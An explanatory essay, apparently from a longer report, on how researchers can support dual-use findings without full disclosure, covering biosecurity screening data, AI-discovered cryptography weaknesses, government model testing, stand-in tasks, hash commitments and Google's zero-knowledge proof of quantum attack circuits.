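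The hazard also changes while the committee deliberates. A list of what the old software missed loses most of its value to a misuser once every supplier has updated, and public design tools may overtake the withheld code. James Diggans of Twist, also a co-author, pointed out in October 2025 that the tools in the study were already two years old, and he wanted the study repeated every six months. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) put the updated software through a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four tools held up well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. But they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools get better. They again left their data with IBBIS.

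Material can also become more dangerous as equipment gets cheaper. Because a committee can release restricted material at any time but cannot recall what it has made public, an author who is unsure about an item should restrict it at first and set a date to review it.

### What a reader without access can believe

Most readers of the *Science* paper will never apply to IBBIS, but they still have good reason to believe that the screening had a flaw, because companies rarely invent flaws in their own products. Employees of Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and several organisations that make screening software co-wrote the paper and reported that their industry's defences had failed.

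The claim that the updates work deserves a little more doubt, since the same companies benefit from it. To their credit, they reported that 3 per cent got through. The July 2026 test also supports the claim, but it came from largely the same team.

Readers have the least reason to believe that the redesigned toxins would have worked. Access to the withheld tiers would not help much, because they contain sequences, screening results and code, and nobody can tell from those whether a protein is poisonous. The best evidence comes from a separate laboratory study that used harmless proteins. According to Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, that study suggests that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes detection by the updated software.

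The public part was mostly what persuaded people in this case. Alexanian recalled that in January 2025, before the tiers were in use, scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found the preprint much more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data.

A restricted tier can raise an outside reader's confidence in a claim, but only if somebody uses it and is free to report the result. Suppose the reader thinks a claim 80 per cent likely to be true, and a year passes without any criticism. If nobody has examined the withheld data, the figure should stay at 80 per cent. If five laboratories have examined them, with a combined 83 per cent chance of finding and announcing any error, as in the earlier example, it should rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.17), or 96 per cent. If non-disclosure terms would keep half of the errors they found from becoming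 public, it should rise only to 87 per cent.

An access agreement should therefore let readers publish their verdict on the central claim, even when they cannot publish the evidence for it. IBBIS could also announce each year how many people applied, how many it approved and how many tried to repeat the work, without revealing any of the withheld data.

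## Outside confirmation and harmless stand-in tests

A reviewer whom readers trust can examine the full report and publish only a verdict on whether the withheld part supports the author's claim. Researchers can also test a harmless task that needs the same skills, instead of the dangerous one, and publish the whole test.

### How much a verdict should change a reader's mind

Suppose a company announces a serious hazard without showing any evidence, and a reader thinks the claim is 10 per cent likely to be true. A checker then examines the evidence in private and confirms the claim. The reader believes this checker is right 90 per cent of the time, whether a claim is true or false. Out of 100 such claims, 10 are true, and the checker confirms 9 of them. The checker also confirms 9 of the 90 false claims. Half of the confirmed claims are therefore true, so the reader's belief should rise from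 10 to 50 per cent.

If a second, equally reliable checker independently confirms the claim, the probability that it is true rises to 90 per cent. Each confirmation multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so they rise from 1:9 before any checks to 1:1 after the first and 9:1 after the second.

The second step fails if both checkers are likely to make the same mistake. Laboratories would have made the same mistake if they had all tested the botulinum toxin with the same weakened antitoxin. Let *s* be the chance that the second checker only repeats the first one's verdict, perhaps because it read the first checker's summary instead of the evidence. The second checker's confirmation then multiplies the odds by (*s* + 0.9(1 − *s*)) / (*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)).

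| Chance that the second checker only repeats the first | Second confirmation multiplies the odds by | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 90% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

A checker's interests matter as well as the data. A checker that gains from saying "yes" will confirm more false claims. If it confirms 90 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones, its confirmation raises belief only from 10 to 17 per cent. Confirmation from a checker that would rather say "no" is much more convincing. For example, a lockmaker might admit to half of the real flaws in its locks and 1 per cent of the imaginary ones, in which case its admission would raise belief from 10 to 85 per cent.

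An author can also weaken a verdict by choosing among checkers. Suppose the author consults three independent checkers in private and names only one who agreed. At least one of the three will confirm a false claim 27 per cent of the time, so the published confirmation raises belief in the claim to 29 per cent rather than 50. The author can prevent this by naming the checker beforehand and promising to publish the verdict either way.

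### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Websites, banks and messaging services rely on encryption based on very hard mathematical problems. A large quantum computer could solve some of them quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore issued standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand quantum ones. In June 2026 President Trump gave US agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

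On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the press release, in which the agency said that frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA and two other US agencies jointly said the discoveries were not an "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, since a serious flaw may still be very expensive to exploit, but the agencies did not say whether that was the reason.

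On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

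The companies also left out which algorithms are weak, how much an attack would cost, and whether it needs a quantum computer. They did not make clear whether both had found the same weakness. If they had, each discovery would come close to independently replicating the other, and would be the best evidence available to the public. Otherwise, each claim would rest on one company's work and whatever checking the government had done.

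The best support in the statement is that both companies are moving up the switch of their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. That would be expensive to do for a claim they did not believe. But both companies benefit when people think their models are powerful, so their word alone deserves less weight than a reluctant admission would.

### Who had checked

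Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed the discovery on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He declined to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Calling it valid suggests that somebody in Britain had assessed it, but Whitehouse did not say whether his staff had repeated the work or only read an American account, so the confirmation could belong near the top or the bottom of the table above.

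Whitehouse probably did more to help the public judge how serious the weakness was than whether it existed. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and said people should not worry about the security of their bank accounts. The NCSC also kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must switch by the end of 2030.

Statements from other well-known organizations and people that week did not add a separate check of the findings. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the government's advice to switch. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, another of the eight, wrote that his company had been briefed. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards after assessing the results "reported by Anthropic", apparently meaning some openly published papers on a different kind of cryptography. The cryptographer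 Shafi Goldwasser also wrote that the authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat, but her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), was about policy, and she did not claim to have seen the undisclosed findings.

| Who spoke | What they said about the undisclosed weaknesses | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | They exist and lie in the mathematics | Their own research |
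| NSA | They affect some cryptography in use | The companies' disclosures |
| NCSC | They are new and valid | Classified information from its US partner |
| The other six technology companies | Nothing directly, but they backed a faster switch | A briefing, at least for Cloudflare |
| NIST | Nothing directly | Published research |
| Goldwasser | The authorities see no immediate and widespread threat | Public statements |

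A reader who counted all of these as independent confirmations would be far too confident, because the public evidence comes from two companies and one or two governments that had consulted one another about it.

The NSA's interests also affect how far its verdict can be trusted. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that cryptographers generally mistrust the agency, although it has been the most useful source of technical information in this case. An agency that wanted to read other people's messages would prefer them to keep using weak encryption, so the NSA's warning to abandon it deserves more weight than its reassurance that the threat is not immediate. The NSA also requires the same replacements for America's own classified networks, which makes it less likely that it is promoting encryption it can already break.

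### Experts without the evidence

Cryptographers could not tell from the official statements how serious the discovery was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London offered three explanations. The discovery could be a new attack on the mathematics of current encryption, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or a better way to correct those computers' errors. The first would be fairly serious if it worked on ordinary computers. Postlethwaite thought no public information made any of the three more plausible than the others. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses were in the mathematics, which seems to rule out the third explanation but not the other two.

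Others were more willing to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the agency's new guidance with its standing advice and named a widely used family of algorithms as probably broken or much weaker than thought. He suspected an attack that needs no quantum computer, because AI companies had found it and nobody had mentioned progress in building quantum machines. Prince told people to assume a broader range of systems was at risk. Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton understood the weaknesses to be theoretical, with no current practical use.

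Valsorda's method shows how a verdict can reveal which system it concerns. A government cannot easily tell people to replace a weak system without indicating which one, and anyone can compare its list with earlier lists. The inference is uncertain here, because the NSA may have listed these algorithms only because it does not currently approve any of them for national security systems. Matishak and Martin point out that the agency did not call any of them broken. The companies' role also became public early, when the Financial Times reported it two days before the joint statement, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

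The people who know the details could have settled the argument, but they did not speak. Soghoian understands that they have sworn secrecy and would risk losing access if they went public. Their silence therefore does not show that they agree with the official account, because a briefed cryptographer who thought the danger overstated would probably not have said so publicly.

Investors reacted before anyone had explained the severity. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Tsai quotes a CoinDesk report that four Bitcoin wallets, inactive since the currency's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses within hours of the US warning. Selling could be reasonable even if the currency was safe. An investor who sees a 10 per cent chance that a flaw will make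 a currency worthless should value it about 10 per cent lower until somebody trustworthy rules the flaw out.

The joint statement was partly meant to calm this reaction. An American official told Caputo and colleagues that nobody was draining bank accounts. More information about severity in the first announcement might have prevented some of the alarm. Officials could have said whether an ordinary computer could carry out an attack, and whether a criminal gang or only a large state could afford one. Such answers carry some risk, since a rival who knows that an attack is cheap has more reason to search for it. But Whitehouse partly answered the second question the next day when he called exploitation "the domain of national security".

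Withholding the method was easier to justify than withholding the severity, but it protects only some of the data. Adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and withholding the method does not protect the messages they already have. This protection also ends when another laboratory makes the same discovery, and laboratories with strong models now know that there is something to find. The companies noted in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

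### The openly published papers

On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published papers giving full details of other results that its models had found. These results concern lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. Anthropic had sent them two weeks earlier to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers. CIRG published its verdict, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), on the same day as the papers.

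The main result is a new way for a quantum computer to attack some lattices that have a regular structure. CIRG calculated that using it against NIST's current standards would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. The result matters because if designers enlarged each structured component of a standard, protection against quantum attack would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The current standards are instead strengthened by adding more components of the same size, so the speed-up does not carry over to them directly.

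Because the papers were public, readers did not have to rely on CIRG. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reviewed them for the security company Trail of Bits within a day and agreed that they do not break lattice cryptography. Anyone who doubted either verdict could look for a mistake. At first nobody could tell whether the NSA was warning about these papers, but publishing them allowed experts to correct the confusion using evidence.

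The misuse test supports most of the difference in treatment. The lattice papers saved attackers almost no work, because anyone with a large enough quantum computer would do better with an older method. The undisclosed weaknesses affect systems that people use now and will need years to replace. If an ordinary computer can exploit them, publishing the method would have helped attackers long before most defenders had switched. The belief test also supported publishing the lattice papers, since governments were about to rely on these standards for decades and needed as many specialists as possible to examine them.

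This justification has two weak points. First, CIRG expects researchers to improve the lattice attack soon and does not yet know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break, so the papers could become more useful to attackers. Second, the public cannot check the facts that would justify keeping the undisclosed weaknesses secret. A panel like CIRG could have examined those weaknesses and published a verdict on their severity, with its members' names. Anthropic evidently knew how to arrange such a review, because it had done so two weeks before publishing the lattice results.

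Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, considers responsible disclosure essential when a finding threatens systems in use, particularly if defenders need time to assess and repair the damage. But she opposes slowing legitimate research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. She attributes the strength of modern cryptography to decades of open inquiry and attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it.

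Her position leaves open how long secrecy should last. If outside cryptographers cannot study the weaknesses, they cannot look for related ones in the remaining systems, which reduces the scrutiny she values. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A company could probably publish much of this about the systems that survived, which would help defenders decide which systems to trust without describing a successful attack. Anthropic and OpenAI might also be able to support their claim with a zero-knowledge proof, so the public would not have to trust a panel.

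### Government verdicts on AI models

Some governments run institutes that test AI models confidentially and publish summaries. In May 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, published results for five language models that it identified only by colour. It asked them more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions and reported that their answers were about as good as those of people with PhD-level training. The public learned how well the models performed without seeing the questions. But regulators and customers could not tell whose models these were, so they could not ask the developers how they planned to respond.

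In November 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart did name a model they had tested before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported on its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and on its safeguards. Naming the model makes a report more useful but puts more strain on the relationship between tester and developer. The institutes relied on companies to grant early access voluntarily, and a tester that needs a company's permission has some reason to avoid offending it. A legal right to test would remove much of that pressure.

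Two institutes can also miss the same hazard. If both use the same questions, or both accept the developer's advice on how to get the best performance from a model, the second verdict adds little evidence. They would do better to design their tests separately and compare results afterwards.

### From a harmless task to a dangerous one

A stand-in task reduces the need for trust, because testers can publish the instructions, the scores and the mistakes. Hobbs could have demonstrated his skill on a Chubb lock fitted to an empty cupboard, and any locksmith could have repeated the trial. In biology, a tester might ask beginners to grow harmless cells and infer from the results how they would manage with a dangerous virus.

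That conclusion rests on several assumptions. The harmless task must require the same skills as the dangerous one and be about as difficult. The participants must resemble the likely misusers in training and persistence. The AI model must help as readily with the dangerous task as with the harmless one, and the dangerous project must have no further obstacle that the test leaves out.

The last assumption can distort the result in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful project has four stages, that a beginner has a 30 per cent chance of passing each, and that the stand-in copies only one of them. The beginner's chance of finishing the project is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent. A trial then shows that AI multiplies the chance of passing the copied stage by 1.4, to 42 per cent. That result is compatible with three different cases. If AI helps only at the copied stage, the chance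 of finishing rises to 1.1 per cent. If it helps equally at all four, the chance rises to 0.42⁴, or 3.1 per cent, nearly four times the original figure. If one stage needs a material that the beginner cannot obtain, the chance is zero with or without AI.

Failure at a stand-in task is often more informative than success. Participants in a study have a working laboratory, a legal source of supplies and no need to hide. If they still fail, a lone beginner in worse conditions will probably fail too. But a determined group could keep trying for years or recruit somebody with training, so even a clear failure in the study does not rule out danger from such a group.

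Safeguards can also cause a mismatch, because a model may help with a harmless stand-in but refuse the dangerous task. The stand-in then shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed. That is the right measure for a model whose weights anyone can download and alter, but it overstates the danger from a well-guarded service. If developers have removed dangerous material from the training data, the model may do well on the stand-in but badly on the real task because it lacks specific knowledge that the stand-in doesn't require.

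### What the trials of novices measured

Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week laboratory trial comparing novices with and without AI. It was the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind when it appeared. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more gifted participants all ended up in one group. The researchers registered in advance that their main outcome would be completing a sequence of three tasks, so they could not pick the most striking result afterwards.

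The group without AI did slightly better, by 1.4 percentage points. By a standard rough calculation, the result is compatible with an effect from using AI of between a loss of about 9 points and a gain of about 6. A gain of 6 would nearly double the completion rate, from 6.6 to about 13 per cent.

Hong and colleagues also found signs that AI helped participants start tasks and get further through the written procedures. These analyses were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than the registered outcome. But if the pattern is real, eight weeks may have been too short for the extra progress to lead to more completions, and someone misusing AI could continue for longer.

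Zhang and colleagues used tasks that were closer to dangerous subjects but took place entirely on computers. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on longer coding tasks, typically one each. The ten non-scientists produced many answers, but a different ten might have used the models more or less skilfully.

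AI helped novices much more with the computer tasks than in the laboratory. Part of the gap may come from how testers write questions. Hong and colleagues observe that experts write the usual benchmark questions in technical language, so a novice can pass a well-formed question to the model. A beginner looking at a cloudy dish of cells must first work out what to ask. Computer tests alone therefore probably overstate how much AI helps with laboratory work, although they may be a fair guide to how much it helps with planning and design.

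Publishing a stand-in test also carries some risk. The choice of tasks indicates which skills the testers consider essential, and separate scores for each stage show where AI helps most. In a well-documented field, this adds little to what specialists have already written. Where it would add more, testers could publish only the overall score and send the stage scores to a government institute.

An institute could also test how well the stand-in predicts the real danger. It could give several models both the public stand-in and a confidential test of dangerous knowledge, then publish only how closely the two sets of scores agree. If the scores agreed closely, outsiders could learn something about the next model's dangerous knowledge from the public test alone. The institute would have to repeat the comparison regularly, because developers can train a model on a public test and raise its score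 without changing its dangerous abilities.

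## Proving a result without showing the method

When an institute or a panel vouches for a secret result, readers have to trust whoever examined it. A zero-knowledge proof reduces that need by letting readers check a claim for themselves without seeing the evidence behind it. In March 2026 Google Quantum AI used such a proof to announce a less resource-intensive way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. About two weeks later a security company forged a proof that Google's software accepted, and in early June a French researcher published circuits much like the ones Google was withholding.

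### The locksmith in the corridor

Suppose a locksmith wants to convince a banker that she can pick a famous lock without showing how. They fit the lock to a door halfway round a ring-shaped corridor with a single entrance, so that it has to be picked from either side. The locksmith goes in and turns left or right while the banker looks away. The banker then walks up to the entrance and calls out the side from which she must return. If she can pick the lock, she can always do this by going through the door when necessary, but if she can't, she will succeed only when she happens to have chosen the right side, which is half the time. The chance of getting through 20 rounds by luck is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

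A zero-knowledge proof must have three properties, and the corridor test has them all. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the checker. *Soundness* means that a dishonest prover with a false claim almost never does. *Zero knowledge* means that the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. Suppose the banker hires an actor who cannot pick locks, agrees on the sides with him beforehand and films 20 perfect rounds. The film would look exactly like one of the real test. Since the banker could make it without knowing how to pick locks, watching the real test cannot have taught the banker how to do it.

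For the same reason, a film of the real test would not convince anyone who was not there. A published proof has to convince strangers, so the challenges must come from something other than a person, and the prover must not be able to predict or control them. Cryptographers usually generate them with a hash function, which also has a simpler use in dual-use reports.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the method but reveals that one exists, so it offers no protection when knowing that a method exists is the hazard.

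### Hash commitments and undisclosed software flaws

A *hash function* is a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called the file's fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or find a second file with the same fingerprint. In a *hash commitment*, an author publishes the fingerprint first and the file later. Readers can then repeat the calculation to check that the author already had the file when the fingerprint came out. The commitment doesn't show that anything in the file is true.

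Anthropic has used hash commitments for software flaws that its AI models found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in April that a new model had found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99 per cent of them still unrepaired. They outlined a few of these and published hashes of the full reports, promising to replace each hash with the report within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw. They conceded that a commitment proves nothing about what the files contain, and that "they could be empty".

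Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 commitments by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry shows only a fingerprint and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers. The entry then also shows the flaw's severity, and it names the software once the period for private repair is over. Entries for withdrawn commitments stay visible.

Withdrawn entries need to stay visible because readers can judge a successful commitment only if they can also count the failures. If withdrawn entries were hidden, somebody could commit to 1,024 documents, each predicting a different sequence of ten coin tosses, and open only the one that turned out to be right. That document would look like remarkable foresight to anyone who did not know about the other 1,023.

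The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or published the fingerprint. An outsider who wants to know how early Anthropic had a report should rely on a saved copy of the page.

For now, the best evidence that the flaws are real is outside confirmation. Six security companies engaged by Anthropic reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2 per cent of them valid. The commitments guarantee that Anthropic cannot quietly rewrite a report after the maintainers have seen it, or pass off a later discovery as an earlier one.

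A commitment can also leak a secret if the file is short. An author who hashes only the name of a weak encryption algorithm hides nothing, because a reader can hash every plausible name and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

### Google's withheld circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography lets the owner of a secret key sign a payment and lets anyone check the signature with the matching public key. No ordinary computer can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one. A large quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, which has been known since 1994. How soon this becomes a danger depends partly on how large the computer must be and how long the calculation takes.

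Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that both figures were much lower than experts had thought. They measured size in *logical qubits*, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, each made of hundreds of physical qubits. They measured work mainly in *Toffoli gates*, the operations that largely determine the running time. The attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. If the attacker did part of the calculation in advance, the rest would take about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might be able to forge a payment before the real one was recorded. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that could do this.

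The team had previously published its circuits in full, including those for breaking RSA, another common form of encryption, but this time it withheld them. Babbush and colleagues thought adversaries might use a detailed blueprint. They also thought it dangerous to hide the resources an attack requires, because developers who overestimate them may wait too long to replace their cryptography. The resource estimates therefore passed the belief test, and the circuits failed the misuse test. The estimates also needed supporting evidence, since a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence and an unsupported warning can itself do harm. Babbush and Neven (2026) said in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to adopt the same approach.

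The proof covered less than the main claim. It concerned only *point addition*, the step that accounts for most of the computing resources the attack needs, and it came in two versions.

| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| **Proved for one point addition** | | |
| Logical qubits, at most | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli-type gates, at most | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
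| Operations of all kinds, at most | 17 million | 17 million |
| **Estimated for the whole attack** | | |
| Logical qubits, at most | 1,200 | 1,450 |
| Toffoli gates, at most | 90 million | 70 million |

For each version, the proof showed that Google had a circuit with a stated fingerprint, that the circuit stayed within these limits, and that it gave the right answer on all 9,024 pseudo-random inputs in a test. (Pseudo-random numbers look random, but anyone with the same starting data can regenerate them.) Google wrote a program that took the secret circuit, calculated its fingerprint, counted its parts and ran the test. This was possible because the circuits belong to a restricted class that an ordinary computer can simulate. Separate software then produced a short proof that the program had finished without finding an error.

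Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* illustrates what such software does with a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. Anyone can check that the program ran correctly, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Readers can calculate the gate count of the whole attack from that of the proved step. The attack uses 28 point additions, and each needs about 197,000 further gates to look up values in a table. For the version with fewer qubits, the total is 28 × (2.7 million + 197,000), or about 81 million gates, which is below the 90 million claimed. This calculation relies on well-known methods, but the proof does not cover it or the hardware assumptions behind the figures of half a million physical qubits and nine minutes.

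### What 9,024 tests can show

Google's program generated the test inputs by feeding the secret circuit into a hash function. Any change to the circuit would also change the inputs, so Google could not choose easy inputs and then design a circuit to suit them.

A circuit that is wrong on a fraction *e* of all inputs passes one test of 9,024 random inputs with probability (1 − *e*)⁹⁰²⁴. If the circuit is wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs, this probability is about 0.00012.

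| Share of inputs on which the circuit is wrong | Chance of passing one test | Average number of circuits tried before one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.00012 | 8,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.000000014 | 70 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 2¹³¹ | about 2¹³¹ |

The last column matters because a prover can take the test in private as often as it likes. A trivial change that does not affect what the circuit does gives the prover a new fingerprint and a new set of inputs. If one set exposes a mistake, the prover can discard that version and try another. A computer can easily try 8,300 versions, so the test is poor evidence that a circuit is right 99.9 per cent of the time. But no amount of computing could find a version that passes the test if the circuit is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Babbush and colleagues claimed only that their circuits were right on at least 99 per cent of inputs,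 and the test supports that claim even if the prover makes many attempts.

People do search for lucky versions. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest to build the most efficient circuit for the same step, using a test modelled on Google's. Of 400 accepted changes to the circuits, 19 consisted mainly of a search for a favourable set of inputs. An adapted version of July's leading circuit was wrong on about 0.19 per cent of 100,000 fresh inputs, and the original seems to have had a similar error rate. The original had passed the test, although a circuit with that error rate would pass only about once in 30 million attempts.

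A small error rate does little to protect Bitcoin, because Shor's algorithm still works when some of the values are wrong. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography auditing company Symbolic Software, points out that Google did not fully explain how errors would build up over the 28 additions. The simplest upper bound is the sum of the error rates. If each addition went wrong 1 per cent of the time, at most 28 per cent of attacks would fail, so most would still succeed.

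An author who needs a stronger guarantee can use more inputs. Testing about 90,000 would rule out an error rate of 0.1 per cent as firmly as Google's test ruled out 1 per cent, although producing the proof would take more computation. Alternatively, the author could publish the circuit's fingerprint first and then generate the inputs from a later public event, such as a lottery draw. Each published fingerprint would then allow only one attempt, and readers could count the fingerprints.

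### The false proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published its own proof. It appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would have beaten both of Google's circuits on every measure. No such circuit existed, but bugs in Google's software caused its original checker to accept the proof. Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper on 15 April. Trail of Bits said the scientific claims were unaffected.

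The flaw was in the program, not in the mathematics of the proof. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a particular program ran and reached a particular result, but this program could reach that result without a genuine circuit. Until the repair, the proof was not much better evidence than Google's word, because anyone who had found the bugs could have produced a similar one. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs require people to trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. Non-specialists who cannot judge a quantum circuit, such as bankers, probably cannot judge a compiler either.

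Trail of Bits says it could find the bugs only because Google had published the checking program with good documentation. An author who relies on such a proof should publish the program too, and preferably invite outsiders to attack it before anybody makes an expensive decision based on the result. Babbush and colleagues also point out that the proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so someone could forge it once a large enough quantum computer exists.

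### The rediscovery

About two months after Google's paper, Schrottenloher (2026) openly published circuits with similar resource requirements in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They need around 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher, who works at the French research institute Inria, released the code so others could reproduce the result, and declined to debate Google's reasons for secrecy.

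Google's own researchers had given him much of what he needed. Craig Gidney, who found the original improvement, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team had already published a key technique in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. The team knew that a reader of its earlier papers could "put two and two together", and did not expect the secret to last the year. The earlier paper was harmless on its own, but a specialist who also had the new resource estimates could work out where to look.

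More than a hundred people took part in the contest, many using AI agents to write and test circuits. By 26 July they had reached a score (qubits multiplied by Toffoli gates) more than 50 per cent below Google's. Part of that gap exists because the contest used an easier version of the task. A circuit adapted to the form the full attack requires needed 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates. Both figures are still below Google's, though Long and colleagues warn that differences in counting rule out a strict comparison.

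Google's proof made this kind of search easier. To prove its claim, Google had to define the task exactly, state the score it had reached and publish a program that could grade any attempt. A contestant with an AI agent needs the same things. When an automatic check makes each trial take little effort, as in the search-cost model, knowing that a solution exists may be enough to justify looking for it. An author should therefore expect a withheld method to be easier to rediscover when a program can check the result than when checking it needs a laboratory.

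Other groups were already improving such circuits, and one in China published related results within days of Google's announcement, so the proof did not cause all of this work. Schrottenloher might have found his circuits without it, though perhaps later.

### Gidney's case for open publication

Gidney now thinks the team should have published everything, and gives three reasons why such proofs are likely to fail again. One is that announcing a secret solution attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He calls the contest a direct consequence of the Google paper.

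Google could reply that it wanted attention because the people who run cryptocurrencies had to learn that their safety margin had shrunk. An open paper with the same resource estimates would also have made headlines, without leaving the method as a puzzle to solve. Researchers might then have spent their time on defences or on checking the published circuits.

Gidney also argues that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. His example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. This is a good argument against expecting a secret to last, but a weak one for open publication, which reveals the solution as well as its existence. At most, it shows that withholding the method gains little. In this case, withholding it gained two months, at a time when nobody had a machine that could use the circuits. The same two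 months could be valuable if attackers already had such a machine and defenders were about to finish a repair.

Gidney's last reason is that the proof identifies people who know the secret, and somebody might threaten or torture them to get it. He thinks it would be foolish to publish such a proof if quantum computers able to break codes already existed and only the author knew how to carry out the attack with few resources. Publishing the details openly removes the motive for coercion. Anonymity might also prevent coercion, and it suits a zero-knowledge proof better than an ordinary report because the proof is equally convincing whoever publishes it. But in a field this small, colleagues might guess who the author is. An author could also give the details to a well-protected institution, though the employees who had read them would still be at risk.

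Babbush and colleagues made a broader argument that Gidney's objections do not fully answer. Computer security experts usually keep a flaw secret while somebody repairs it, and allow more time when the repair is hard. Replacing the cryptography in a currency with no central owner is very hard. But the secret would have had to last for years. Google's own target for switching to safer cryptography is 2029, and the circuits were public by June 2026.

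The proof helped change some people's plans. Symbolic Software cited Google's result in advising all its clients to build new systems with post-quantum cryptography. It called the evidence strong but not conclusive, and its main reason for the advice was that switching too early costs money, while switching too late can expose secrets permanently. A less rigorous warning from Google's team might have led to the same advice.

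Symbolic Software mainly objected that a proof only lets readers verify a claim somebody else has chosen, not audit the work. They can confirm that the circuit passes the test, but cannot look for a more efficient version or notice a mistake in the reasoning around it. The company asked for independent reproduction, which Schrottenloher soon supplied with open circuits. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argues that security teams had needed these circuits in March.

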